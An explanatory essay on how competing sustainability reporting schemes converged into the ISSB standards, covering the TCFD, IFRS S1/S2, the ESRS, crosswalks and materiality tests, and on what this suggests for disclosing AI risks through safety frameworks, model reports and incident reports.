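# What the convergence of sustainability reporting teaches about AI risk disclosure

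## What do climate reports and AI safety reports have in common?

In sustainability reports, companies publish information about their environmental and social risks and effects, such as greenhouse gas emissions, exposure to floods or conditions in their factories. From about 2000, many organisations wrote competing schemes for these reports. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued standards that combined several of these schemes, and governments have since adopted, altered or resisted them. Reporting on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. AI developers now publish policies on severe risks and reports on individual models, and they notify authorities of serious failures, partly by choice and partly because laws in the European Union and several US states require it.

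Both kinds of reporting exist because a company knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and most outsiders cannot make it tell them. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1*, which explains the reasoning behind its general standard, notes that many investors and lenders cannot demand information from a company directly and must rely on its public reports. People who worry about AI are in much the same position. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies because outsiders cannot see how a company manages its AI risks internally. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, mentioned discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. A company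 that discloses nothing may still manage its risks well and keep quiet to protect a competitive advantage, and a company that discloses a risk may do so for show. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock market.

Several authorities also ask about the same risks in different words. When the ISSB consulted on its draft standards in 2022, many companies outside Europe and the US feared "double reporting", once under the new standards and again under European or American rules. An AI developer can now face the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and the HAIP reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the path that climate reporting took, from inconsistent voluntary reports to a common framework and then to legal duties.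 However, climate reporters could count tonnes of carbon dioxide, while many effects of AI are hard to quantify, as the non-profit Partnership on AI concedes in its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026).

### Frameworks, standards and laws

A framework gives principles and leaves the method to the company, while a disclosure standard sets detailed requirements for what a report must contain. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards on companies' effects on the world, makes this distinction in *ESG standards, frameworks and everything in between* (2022), though people use the two terms loosely. A law, unlike either, compels the company to report.

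In climate reporting, the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) are a framework, organized under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) are a standard in the strict sense. The EU's Accounting Directive, the law behind them, requires certain companies to report using them. Because the EU sets out the duty to report and the content of the reports in separate texts, it can change one without changing the other. A directive of February 2026 cut the number of companies that must report. In July, the European Commission shortened the standards in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), working from a draft that dropped 61% of the mandatory data points.

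AI has examples of all three. Partnership on AI's recommendations are a framework. They borrow the TCFD's four-part structure and expressly create no new reporting requirement. STREAM, which sets out what a model report should contain about chemical and biological tests, works as a standard, though a demanding one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that no single model report had met its criteria. The AI Act is a law, and it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

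The label "framework" doesn't reliably show what kind of document something is. Researchers call STREAM a framework, and the HAIP reporting framework is a list of questions. A developer's "safety framework" is the company's own policy on risk, not a scheme for reporting.

### When reports are comparable, and when they are useful

Comparability is the degree to which differences between two reports reflect differences between the companies and not between their methods. It is easy to mistake for uniformity. In *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), staff of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which sets rules for financial accounts, gave the example of two airlines that both list "aircraft" among their assets. If one flies freight and the other passengers, or one flies long routes and the other short ones, their planes wear out at different rates and earn money in different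 ways. The shared label helps readers compare the airlines only if they can also see these differences.

Figures in both climate reports and AI safety reports can be hard to compare because companies measure them differently. The revised ESRS let a company count the emissions of operations that it controls either financially or operationally. An oil company that runs a field in which it holds a small stake may therefore count all of the field's emissions under operational control and none under financial control. Most AI developers measure the danger of a new model against existing AI models, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains, but Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as the baseline, so two developers could each report a small added risk and mean quite different things by it.

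Information is decision-useful if it can change a choice that a reader faces. A bank that learns that a borrower's warehouses stand on a flood plain may charge more for the loan. A hospital that learns that a skin cancer model is less accurate on darker skin may decline to buy it. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the European standards, companies judge usefulness by what groups of readers need and do not have to serve every individual reader. Two reports can be comparable and still useless, for instance if both describe the company's committees at length, which Partnership on AI warns companies against.

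### Whose harm counts

A company cannot report everything, so every scheme needs a test of what matters, which accountants call materiality.

The IASB treats information as financially material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of investors and lenders. The ISSB uses the same test. A carbon tax that raises a cement maker's costs qualifies, as does a chatbot lawsuit that threatens the developer's revenue.

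Under impact materiality, the test GRI uses, information matters if it concerns the company's significant effects on people or the environment. The cement maker's contribution to global warming counts even if nobody ever charges the company for it. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI case in which changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. That drop matters to the outlets and their readers whether or not it affects Google's accounts.

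Double materiality requires a company to report information that matters either to its finances or to its effects on people and the environment. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) follow this rule, so a cement maker reports both the carbon tax it pays and the warming its emissions cause. An AI developer under the same rule would report both a lawsuit against it and the readers that publishers lose to its products.

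Defenders of the financial test argue that it catches most harms in the end, because harm to others returns to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost customers. EFRAG accepts that this can happen, but also that some impacts matter only for their effects on others. Allmendinger and colleagues tested the argument for AI. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and matched them by type of risk to 328 companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

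The figure of one half depends on how finely one sorts the harms. If any mention of any AI harm counts as a match, 26% of the incidents still go unmatched. The gap between kinds of harm is harder to explain away. The researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that companies report harms in their filings when the harms damage the company itself or when a particular victim can hold it to account. A reporting scheme for AI that copied the investors' test would have the same gap, however well its forms matched those of other countries.

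### The AI documents and their readers

AI developers make three main kinds of disclosures. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify them mostly by their revenue and the computing power they use in training.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. It usually sets thresholds, which are levels of ability or danger at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A model report covers one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, and readers can look there for signs that the developer followed its framework. Developers also call model reports "system cards" or "transparency reports." The second name can be confusing because technology companies have long used it for accounts of how they handle user data and moderate content.

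Incident reports describe cases in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and their readers are often officials. Under the AI Act, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems go to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also allows for reports to industry bodies. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, so the public learns of most incidents in other ways.

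Model documentation is a technical file, mostly unpublished, that describes how a developer built a model, what data it was built from, and what uses it was built for. Regulators read it to check compliance, and companies that build the model into their own products read it to understand the model.

Partnership on AI has graded how much different audiences use several kinds of report. A "primary" audience uses the report widely, a "relevant" audience uses it often, and a "limited" audience has some members who may use it. The grades are the organisation's general judgement, not survey results.

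| Report | Investors | Civil society and labour | Regulators | Business customers and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| ESRS sustainability statements | Primary | Primary | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
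| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

Investors are a main audience for the two corporate reports but not for either AI document. The ISSB could settle many disputes over content by asking what an investor or lender needs. Anyone writing rules for model reports has to consider regulators who check compliance, customers who care whether the product works, insurers who price the risk and researchers who want to know how dangerous the model is.

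All these readers also need a reason to believe the report. In financial and sustainability reporting, that reason is often assurance, an independent professional's opinion on the report, given with limited (lower) or reasonable (higher) confidence. AI safety frameworks have no standardised external audits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Identical rules, accepted reports, comparable reports

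Calls to "harmonise" disclosure often run together aims that need different tools.

Identical rules mean every jurisdiction adopts the same text. A global baseline is looser, setting minimum disclosures that every jurisdiction requires and may add to. The ISSB designed its standards as a global baseline.

Interoperability means that a company can use one report, or one body of evidence, to satisfy several sets of rules, even if the rules differ. Officials can make this possible by publishing a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one set of rules to its counterpart in another. Legislators can also write an equivalence clause, which treats compliance with another authority's rule as compliance with their own. Both save the company work without directly benefiting the report's readers.

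Reports are more useful when readers can compare them, and that depends more on how things are measured than on how the law is worded. European banks have long used the same international accounting rules, yet the EU's securities regulator found in 2013 that they differed so much in what they counted as interest income that readers could compare their net interest income only to a limited extent. Conversely, AI developers under quite different laws could publish comparable results by running the same test in the same way.

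An invented case shows how far apart acceptance and comparability can be. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have models of exactly equal skill: each can carry out an attack on a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish. Two authorities require developers to report whether a model has crossed the developer's own threshold for cyber risk, and each authority accepts a report written for the other. Alder's threshold concerns ability, so Alder reports that its model has crossed it. Birch's threshold concerns expected harm, which it sets at $500 million a year. Birch estimates that its model will lead to 400 extra attacks a year, that one in twenty will succeed, and that each success will cost $2 million:

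400 × 0.05 × $2 million = $40 million a year

Birch sells access only to customers it has vetted and assumes that this cuts the harm to a quarter, which gives an estimate of $10 million. It therefore reports that its model has not crossed the threshold. Each company has satisfied both authorities with one report, but anyone who compares the two reports will wrongly conclude that Alder's model is more dangerous.

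Real thresholds differ in much this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that three leading developers had published by July 2026. OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much additional harm to expect from it, so the same ability could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues call for harmonisation, by which they mean a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Without it, they argue, a company with a weak or unverifiable threshold can claim much the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken theirs.

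## How did competing sustainability standards merge into one?

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum for AI developers. Companies that report on sustainability got one from the ISSB in 2023. Before that, a company could choose among at least six schemes, including those from GRI, CDP (once the Carbon Disclosure Project), the Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB), the International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC), the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) and the TCFD.

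CDP, CDSB, GRI, IIRC and SASB described their schemes side by side in their *Statement of Intent to Work Together Towards Comprehensive Corporate Reporting* (2020). The example in the table's last column is a hypothetical drinks company that pumps groundwater in a dry region.

| Scheme | What a company reports | Main readers | What the drinks company would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI Standards | Its significant effects on the economy, the environment and people | Anyone concerned, including workers, communities and governments | What its pumping does to villages that share the water |
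| CDP questionnaires | Answers to set questions on climate, water and forests | Users of CDP's data platform | Its answers on water |
| CDSB Framework | Environmental matters that belong in the annual report | Investors and lenders | The water shortage, if it could seriously affect the company's finances or strategy |
| Integrated Reporting Framework (IIRC) | How it creates value from six "capitals", including natural and human capital as well as money | Mainly investors | How its profits depend on the water that it uses up |
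| SASB Standards | Metrics chosen for its industry | Investors and lenders | Water figures set for drinks makers |
| TCFD recommendations | Its climate-related risks and opportunities | Investors, lenders and insurers | How worse droughts could raise its costs |

CDP had no formal power to set standards, but over 8,400 companies, worth more than half of the world's stock market value, used its questionnaires in 2019. The other four bodies accepted that its questions worked as a standard in practice.

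SASB contributed metrics specific to each industry. Its nine-member board looked for evidence that an issue affected the revenue, costs, assets, liabilities or cost of capital of companies in an industry, and it consulted mainly companies and investors. A drinks maker and a bank therefore had different figures to report. This makes it easier to compare two drinks makers, but turning the metrics into law requires adopting a separate list for each industry.

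GRI's 15-member board included people from business, investment, labour and civil society, and it considered whether disclosure was in the public interest.

In their joint statement, the five bodies argued that these schemes fitted inside one another, with the investors' topics forming a subset of GRI's. A topic could move into the subset as its financial effects became clear, as staff health did for many companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A company could then collect its data once and use it for several audiences. But according to GRI's *A powerful interim step towards a single, coherent global set* (2020), reporting companies wanted less complexity and an end to overlapping disclosures "more than anything".

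### The TCFD's short list

The TCFD grew out of a 2015 request from the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. They asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors threats to the world's financial system, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) explains that investors who know too little about a risk may misprice assets, and that markets may then correct abruptly.

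The FSB set up the task force in December 2015 under Michael Bloomberg and chose its 32 members: 16 from finance, eight from other industries and eight other experts. It told them their recommendations would be voluntary and should not "add to the already well developed body of existing disclosure schemes". The members drew on those schemes where they could. They received more than 300 responses to a draft.

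Their final report of June 2017 makes four recommendations, one under each heading, and breaks them into 11 "recommended disclosures", often called the 11 recommendations.

| Heading | What the company should describe or disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. How the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities |
| | 2. What part management plays in assessing and managing them |
| Strategy | 3. The risks and opportunities it has identified over the short, medium and long term |
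| | 4. Their impact on its business, strategy and financial planning |
| | 5. How well its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including warming of 2°C or less |
| Risk management | 6. How it identifies and assesses climate-related risks |
| | 7. How it manages them |
| | 8. How these processes fit into its overall risk management |
| Metrics and targets | 9. The metrics it uses to assess climate-related risks and opportunities |
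| | 10. Its Scope 1, Scope 2 and, if appropriate, Scope 3 greenhouse gas emissions, and the related risks |
| | 11. Its targets and its performance against them |

Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 emissions come from making the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its value chain, from the farms that supply a drinks maker to the fridges that cool its bottles.

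The task force wanted companies to publish these disclosures in their annual financial filings, where the finance director and audit committee would probably check them. Companies were to include governance and risk management in every case, but strategy and metrics only if the information was financially material. The task force asked companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue in energy, transport, materials and buildings, or food and forestry to consider publishing their strategy and metrics disclosures elsewhere even if the information was not material. These companies made up about 2,250 of the roughly 15,000 in those industries but produced over 90% of the industries' Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

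Several features made the list easy for regulators to copy. The G20's finance ministers and central banks had asked for it, so a national regulator that adopted it was acting on a request its own government had helped to make. Banks and large companies had helped to write it, which made it harder for them to call it unworkable. It also fitted existing law. Most G20 countries already required listed companies to disclose material risks, and the TCFD could present its recommendations as a better way to meet that duty.

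Length also mattered, because a regulator can put 11 items into a rule or simply refer to them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates listed companies, chose to refer to them. Its rulebook entry *TCFD Final Report* defines the term as the June 2017 report and links to it, so other rules can use the term without repeating the report's contents.

The list was short partly because it left hard choices to companies. A company reports the metrics it uses itself and picks most of its own scenarios. Two drinks makers could follow all 11 items and still publish figures that couldn't be compared. For a regulator in 2017, this was probably worth accepting, because later rules could add detail under the agreed headings.

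The older schemes could also fit under the headings. The five bodies mapped their texts to the TCFD's in an appendix to their 2020 statement. CDSB and SASB had counterparts for all 11 disclosures, GRI had them for all but the one on climate scenarios, and CDP's questions matched the section on metrics and targets. A company that already used one of these schemes could therefore meet much of the TCFD's list without starting again.

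### From a joint statement to one board

By 2020 several groups were asking for a single standard-setter, and many looked to the IFRS Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the IASB and its accounting standards. Accountancy Europe, a body representing accountants, proposed in December 2019 that the foundation should host a board for non-financial reporting. In January 2020 the European Commission announced plans to develop its own standards. The foundation's trustees said in May that they were exploring a role, and agreed in June to consult the public.

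The five bodies published their joint statement in September 2020. They wanted the standards written for investors to sit "under one roof" with financial accounting, while GRI went on writing for a wider audience. They also promised to work with the foundation and with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of stock market regulators, but did not yet promise to merge. Accounting Today's *Sustainability groups come together on prototypes of disclosure standards* reported that they followed up with an open letter to Erik Thedéen, who chaired IOSCO's task force on sustainable finance.

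The foundation opened its consultation that autumn. In March 2021 it formed a working group with several existing schemes to draft text for a future board. Members included CDSB, SASB, the IIRC, the TCFD, the IASB and the World Economic Forum. IOSCO attended as an observer, and GRI was not a member.

On 3 November 2021, at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, Erkki Liikanen, chair of the IFRS Foundation's trustees, announced the creation of the ISSB. The foundation's *An update on the ISSB at COP26* (2021) also announced that it would absorb CDSB and the Value Reporting Foundation, which SASB and the IIRC had merged to form. CDSB joined on 31 January 2022. The Value Reporting Foundation followed in August, two months later than planned, and the ISSB took over the SASB Standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Using ISSB Industry-based Guidance when applying ISSB Standards* (2025). CDP gave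 up CDSB, which it had started, but remained a separate organisation.

The ISSB moved quickly, partly because its chair, Emmanuel Faber, and vice-chair, Suzanne Lloyd, published draft standards in March 2022, before the board had enough members to vote. The trustees had given them special powers to do this, and the committee that supervises procedure did not object. The drafts built on the working group's prototypes, which had not gone through the foundation's usual process. The ISSB argues that this was acceptable because the prototypes came from schemes that had already consulted the public at length. That is a reasonable defence for the parts taken from the TCFD, but a weaker one for the choices about how to combine the schemes, which nobody had consulted on before.

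The ISSB received 735 letters and survey responses in its public consultation on the drafts, and most respondents agreed with using the TCFD's structure. The board then concentrated on the points that had divided people. For example, it dropped the phrase "enterprise value", which many readers had taken to mean that the standards applied only to listed companies, but kept its focus on investors.

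The ISSB issued the final standards, IFRS S1 and IFRS S2, in June 2023, and IOSCO endorsed them on 25 July. IOSCO's board has 35 members, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and its wider membership regulates more than 95% of the world's securities markets, as Thomson Reuters (2023) reported. The endorsement doesn't bind its members. IOSCO asked them to consider how they might "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" the standards, and added that it was not endorsing any other standards that IFRS S1 and S2 refer to.

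The TCFD then closed after its recommendations became the core of IFRS S2. The online library Altiorem now keeps the TCFD's 2017 *Final report* for historical purposes and directs readers to the IFRS Foundation. GRI is still independent but has signed a memorandum of understanding with the foundation.

### What IFRS S1 and S2 require

IFRS S1 sets the general rules for all sustainability topics, and IFRS S2 applies them to climate. ISSB's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) requires a company to disclose material information about every sustainability-related risk or opportunity that could reasonably affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The company reports this information under the TCFD's four headings, which now cover all sustainability topics, including water and labour, as well as climate.

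The ISSB gives the example of a drinks company operating where water is scarce. The company might describe how its water use affects communities that rely on the same source, and how overuse could lead it to lose customers or face taxes and limits on its pumping. It would report the effects on communities only because those effects could in turn harm the company.

Much of IFRS S1 ties the new disclosures to the accounts. The disclosures must cover the same group of companies and the same period as the accounts, come out at the same time and form part of the same financial reports. The data and assumptions must also match as far as accounting rules allow. A company that discloses a climate plan to close a coal plant in 2030 should therefore have a good explanation if its accounts assume the plant will run until 2045.

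In 2023 the ISSB had detailed standards only for climate, so it pointed companies to existing standards for other topics. Companies must consider whether the SASB Standards apply, and they may also consider GRI's standards or the ESRS. The new system could therefore include SASB's industry metrics without the ISSB having to rewrite them first.

Climate gets more detail. ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) keeps the TCFD's headings and tightens what goes under them:

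- Scope 3 emissions are a standard requirement, where the TCFD had asked for them "if appropriate". Companies must calculate all three scopes with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting method, unless their regulator or stock exchange requires another one.
- A company must test its strategy against climate scenarios, and reveal whether any of them matches the latest international climate agreement. Companies with less exposure or fewer skills can use simpler methods.
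- It must report how much of its business is vulnerable to climate change itself and to the shift away from fossil fuels, how much is aligned with climate-related opportunities, and how much it is investing in response.
- It must give any internal carbon price that it uses in decisions, and the share of executives' pay that depends on climate goals.
- It must disclose metrics specific to its industry, after considering those in guidance that the ISSB developed from the SASB Standards.
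- If it has a target for net emissions, it must also give the gross target and explain how far it plans to rely on carbon credits, which represent cuts or removals made elsewhere.

In December 2025, the ISSB relaxed one of its rules to let banks and other financial companies leave emissions linked to derivatives out of their Scope 3 figures, if they explain what they left out.

Both standards make concessions to companies that find this difficult. A company need only use information that is available "without undue cost or effort", though it may not ignore what it already knows. It can omit a figure for a financial effect that it cannot separate from others, or when the figure would be too uncertain to be useful. It can also omit a figure for a future effect that it lacks the skills to estimate. It must explain each omission, so investors can at least tell a small effect from an unmeasured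 one. *ISSB issues IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) explains that a company may report on climate alone in its first year.

A company may claim to comply only if it has applied all the requirements, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Applying IFRS S1 when reporting only climate-related disclosures* (2025).

### Why the merger came when it did

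Investors were asking for convergence. Around the start of 2020, BlackRock and State Street, two of the largest asset managers, wrote publicly to company boards to ask for disclosures in line with SASB's industry guidelines, and BlackRock also asked for reports under the TCFD. But pressure alone doesn't explain the timing. The TCFD had recorded investors' complaints about inconsistent and non-comparable reports in 2017, and the response then was another scheme. Companies had also been telling GRI about overlapping disclosures for more than two decades. The difference in 2020 was that very large investors named the schemes they preferred, which gave SASB and the TCFD an advantage over the rest.

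The choice of the IFRS Foundation as host probably mattered more. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use its accounting standards (IFRS Foundation, 2023), so many governments already had a legal procedure for bringing its texts into national law, and company accountants and auditors knew how to work with them. GRI and SASB had nothing comparable. Yet the foundation had overseen accounting standards for nearly 20 years, since 2001, before it took an interest in sustainability. By late 2019, accountants were urging it to act. The European Commission's plan for its own standards may also have hurried it, since a finished European set could have become the world's default. That is an inference from the order of events, and the five bodies publicly welcomed Europe's plans as a help to a global solution.

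Regulators were involved from early on. IOSCO formally endorsed the standards only after they were complete, but the prospect of endorsement could have motivated the merger. IOSCO published the criteria it would use to judge the standards in June 2021, five months before the ISSB existed, and it observed the working group drafting the prototypes. The bodies that gave up their independence therefore had good reason to expect regulators to take the result seriously. They also had a precedent, because IOSCO's endorsement of the foundation's accounting standards some 20 years earlier had helped those standards spread. Accounting Today's *IOSCO endorses ISSB standards* describes IOSCO as an early supporter of the ISSB as a way to bring the standard-setters together.

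The work went quickly because it built on texts that were already accepted. The final standards came less than 20 months after the announcement in Glasgow, and the board could spend that time on disputed points because most of the structure was already familiar. A merger would have been harder before 2017, when there was no TCFD report for everyone to build on. But the accepted texts do little to explain why the bodies agreed to merge, since they had already had most of these texts for years.

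The host and the regulators' backing seem to best explain when the standards merged, and the older texts seem to best explain how quickly. With only one merger to study, nobody can separate these causes cleanly, and much of the evidence comes from organisations that were campaigning for the merger. For example, the five bodies wrote that conditions were "ripe" in a document that asked readers for their support.

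The merger also depended on a shared audience, a condition implicit in all these explanations. CDSB, SASB, the IIRC and the TCFD wrote mainly for people who invest in companies or insure them, so the investors' test of materiality suited them all. GRI wanted fewer overlapping schemes as much as the others did, and had offered to build on a common set of topics with them. But its readers also include people affected by companies, such as villagers whose wells run dry, and the ISSB declined to extend its standards beyond what investors need.

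## How do jurisdictions accept reports written under another's rules?

The ISSB's standards bind a company only when a government or regulator puts them into its own rules, so a company that works in several countries needs to know whether a report written for one authority will satisfy another. Authorities link their rules in four main ways. They write the ISSB standards into national law, treat them as a baseline and add to them, publish a crosswalk between them and their own standards, or pass an equivalence clause that allows reports written under rules judged equivalent.

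### Writing the standard into national law

Mexico took the most direct route by adopting IFRS S1 and S2 in January 2025 for most companies that issue securities there, but not financial firms. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) lists 16 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's own text by July 2026, among them Ghana, Malaysia, Nigeria and Türkiye. Investors can check a Mexican report and a Malaysian one against the same requirements.

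Each country still decides which companies report, when they start and whether anyone checks the result. Bolivia will require reports from every entity that engages in economic activity, while Jordan requires them only from the companies in one stock index and, at first, only on climate. Mexican companies must obtain limited assurance and later reasonable assurance. Costa Rica has no current proposal to make assurance mandatory. Emissions figures from a Mexican company and a Costa Rican company can therefore appear under the same heading even though only the Mexican company had to have its figure checked.

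National versions of a standard can also become outdated. When the ISSB relaxed its rule on derivatives in December 2025, any country that had copied the earlier wording into its law had to decide whether to adopt the change.

### Adding to a baseline

Nine more jurisdictions on Deloitte's list, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, had adopted local standards that build on the ISSB's. China has also issued such standards, a general one in November 2024 and a climate one in December 2025, but has not said when companies must start using them. According to a GRI briefing paper described in Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026), China, India and the EU are all building mandatory systems that cover both companies' financial risks and their effects on people and the environment.

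Local additions do little harm to comparability if readers can still pick out the common part. EY's *Unlocking a single sustainability report for ESRS & ISSB Standards* says one report can be used in many countries only if local disclosures don't obscure the information investors need. But a government that writes its own version of the standards can also change the common part, and EY names the UK, Japan and Australia as places that make certain changes. A company with subsidiaries in all three has to check each version for differences, and so does anyone who compares their reports.

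### How the IFRS Foundation grades alignment

In 2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or otherwise used the ISSB's standards or were finalising steps towards doing so. It published profiles of 17 that had made their decisions and shorter "snapshots" of 16 that had not.

| Stage | What the jurisdiction aims for or proposes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | Fully adopting the ISSB's standards | 14 |
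| | Adopting the climate requirements only | 2 |
| | Partially incorporating the standards | 1 |
| Not yet final | Standards fully aligned with the ISSB's (such as Canada's), or designed to give "functionally aligned" results (such as Japan's) | 12 |
| | Including a significant portion of the ISSB's disclosures | 3 |
| | Considering whether to permit use of the standards | 1 |

The grades for the 17 jurisdictions reflect their stated targets, which may be ahead of what their companies do today. Ghana, for example, was among the 17, but its first mandatory reports will cover 2027.

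The "fully adopting" grade also includes jurisdictions that wrote their own version of the standards. Deloitte lists six of the 17 as using local standards, and the foundation put only three of the 17 outside its top grade, so at least three of the "full" adopters must be among those six. That may matter little if the differences are small, but an investor can't tell from the grade alone whether they are.

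The EU was the hardest case to grade. The foundation had described it as "fully adopting ISSB Standards by interoperability", although the EU has its own standards and its own materiality test. The foundation based this description on a crosswalk between the two sets of standards, and kept the description unchanged while the EU revised its standards.

### The crosswalk between the ISSB and European standards

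*ESRS–ISSB Standards Interoperability Guidance* (IFRS Foundation and EFRAG, 2024) is the crosswalk between the two sets of standards. EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, drafted the ESRS. The two bodies had already worked together while writing their standards, so the guidance mostly records agreement. Their definitions of financial materiality are aligned, and they share many other definitions. Almost all of the ISSB's climate disclosures also appear in the ESRS.

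The guidance compares the two sets of climate disclosures in detail and explains what a company that starts with one set needs to know to comply with both. How much the company must add depends on which set it starts with.

When the guidance came out, Chiara Del Prete, who chaired EFRAG's technical expert group, said that companies already reporting under the ESRS had "a very limited number of points to consider" to meet the ISSB's standards as well (EFRAG, 2024). EY identifies industry metrics as one remaining difference. IFRS S2 requires companies to consider the ISSB's industry guidance, which the European standards treat as an optional aid. On subjects other than climate, a company can use its ESRS disclosures to help meet the ISSB's general requirements.

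A company that starts with IFRS S2 has much more to do. It must assess its effects on people and the environment and report the significant ones, including climate effects that pose no risk to its own finances. It must also consider nine European standards on other topics, such as pollution, biodiversity, workers in its supply chain and business conduct, and report on the topics that are material to it. Emmanuel Faber, the ISSB's chair, described the result as a "module" for the global baseline with extra European disclosures on top.

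The Commission revised the European side of this crosswalk in July 2026, and companies must use the new text from the 2027 financial year. The revised standards keep double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*, so the largest difference from the ISSB's standards remains. But they have fewer mandatory data points, so a company that starts from the ISSB's standards has less to add.

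Some of the changes bring the two sets of standards closer. The European Commission let companies choose between financial and operational control when they count emissions, partly to align with global standards. More companies can now use one emissions total in both reports. A company that counts emissions in proportion to its ownership, which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol also permits, would still have to recalculate them. The choice may also make European companies harder to compare with one another.

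Other changes make the two sets of standards less alike. The Commission gave companies an extra year before they must report the financial effects they expect. It also let financial institutions leave out investments they manage for clients, while IFRS S2 requires asset managers to report the emissions of the assets they manage. A European company that uses these reliefs may need to prepare more information before it can claim to comply with the ISSB's standards. IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of company auditors, warns that the revised standards create no "automatic or direct compliance pathway" to IFRS S1 and S2.

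For the 2026 financial year, companies may use the old European standards, the old standards with some of the new reliefs, or the new standards, as long as they say which. Anyone applying the 2024 guidance to a report for that year must first check which option the company chose.

### Where a crosswalk misleads

Two requirements matched in a crosswalk can still produce different numbers. *Lost in Translation*, a report from the Future of Sustainable Data Alliance, gives several examples, which XBRL International's *Interoperable in theory, approximate in practice* summarises. The alliance's members include Bloomberg, MSCI and S&P Global, which have to reconcile such figures for their customers.

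The two sets of rules differ most clearly on executive pay. Under the ISSB's rules, a company reports the percentage of executives' pay that depends on climate. Under the ESRS, it reports the proportion of variable pay for its administrative, management and supervisory bodies that depends on sustainability targets. Suppose that the same people count under both rules and earn €10 million in total, of which €4 million is variable. If €0.5 million of the variable pay depends on cutting emissions and another €0.5 million on reducing workplace injuries, the company would report 5% under the ISSB's rules and 25% under the ESRS.

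ISSB: €0.5 million ÷ €10 million = 5%

ESRS: €1 million ÷ €4 million = 25%

Both answers are correct. An investor who put them in one column would conclude that the company had two quite different pay policies.

The standards also use different names for the same metric. Scope 1 emissions are "gross" in the ESRS, "absolute gross" in the ISSB's standards and "gross direct" in GRI's. A person will see that these mean the same thing, but software may treat them as three metrics. The alliance wants EFRAG and the ISSB to build a more exact mapping that marks each pair of requirements as identical, similar, different or absent on one side, and to attach it to the digital labels that companies put on their data. Software could then check the mapping, and EFRAG and the ISSB could issue a new version whenever a standard changed. This would handle changes such as the 2026 revision far better than a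 PDF can. The mapping wouldn't help with another of the alliance's examples, in which a company's annual report and sustainability report gave different emissions for the same period because one used worst-case values.

### Why the two materiality tests limit acceptance

Some disclosures required by the ESRS have no equivalent in the ISSB's standards, so no crosswalk can match them. For example, a clothing company's supplier might release dye into a river that a village uses for washing and fishing. Suppose the local authorities do nothing, customers never hear of it and the supplier's prices stay the same. Under the ESRS, the company must report the pollution if it is significant. Under IFRS S1, it doesn't have to, because the pollution doesn't affect its prospects.

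A European report can therefore contain everything that an ISSB report needs, but an ISSB report cannot stand in for a European one.

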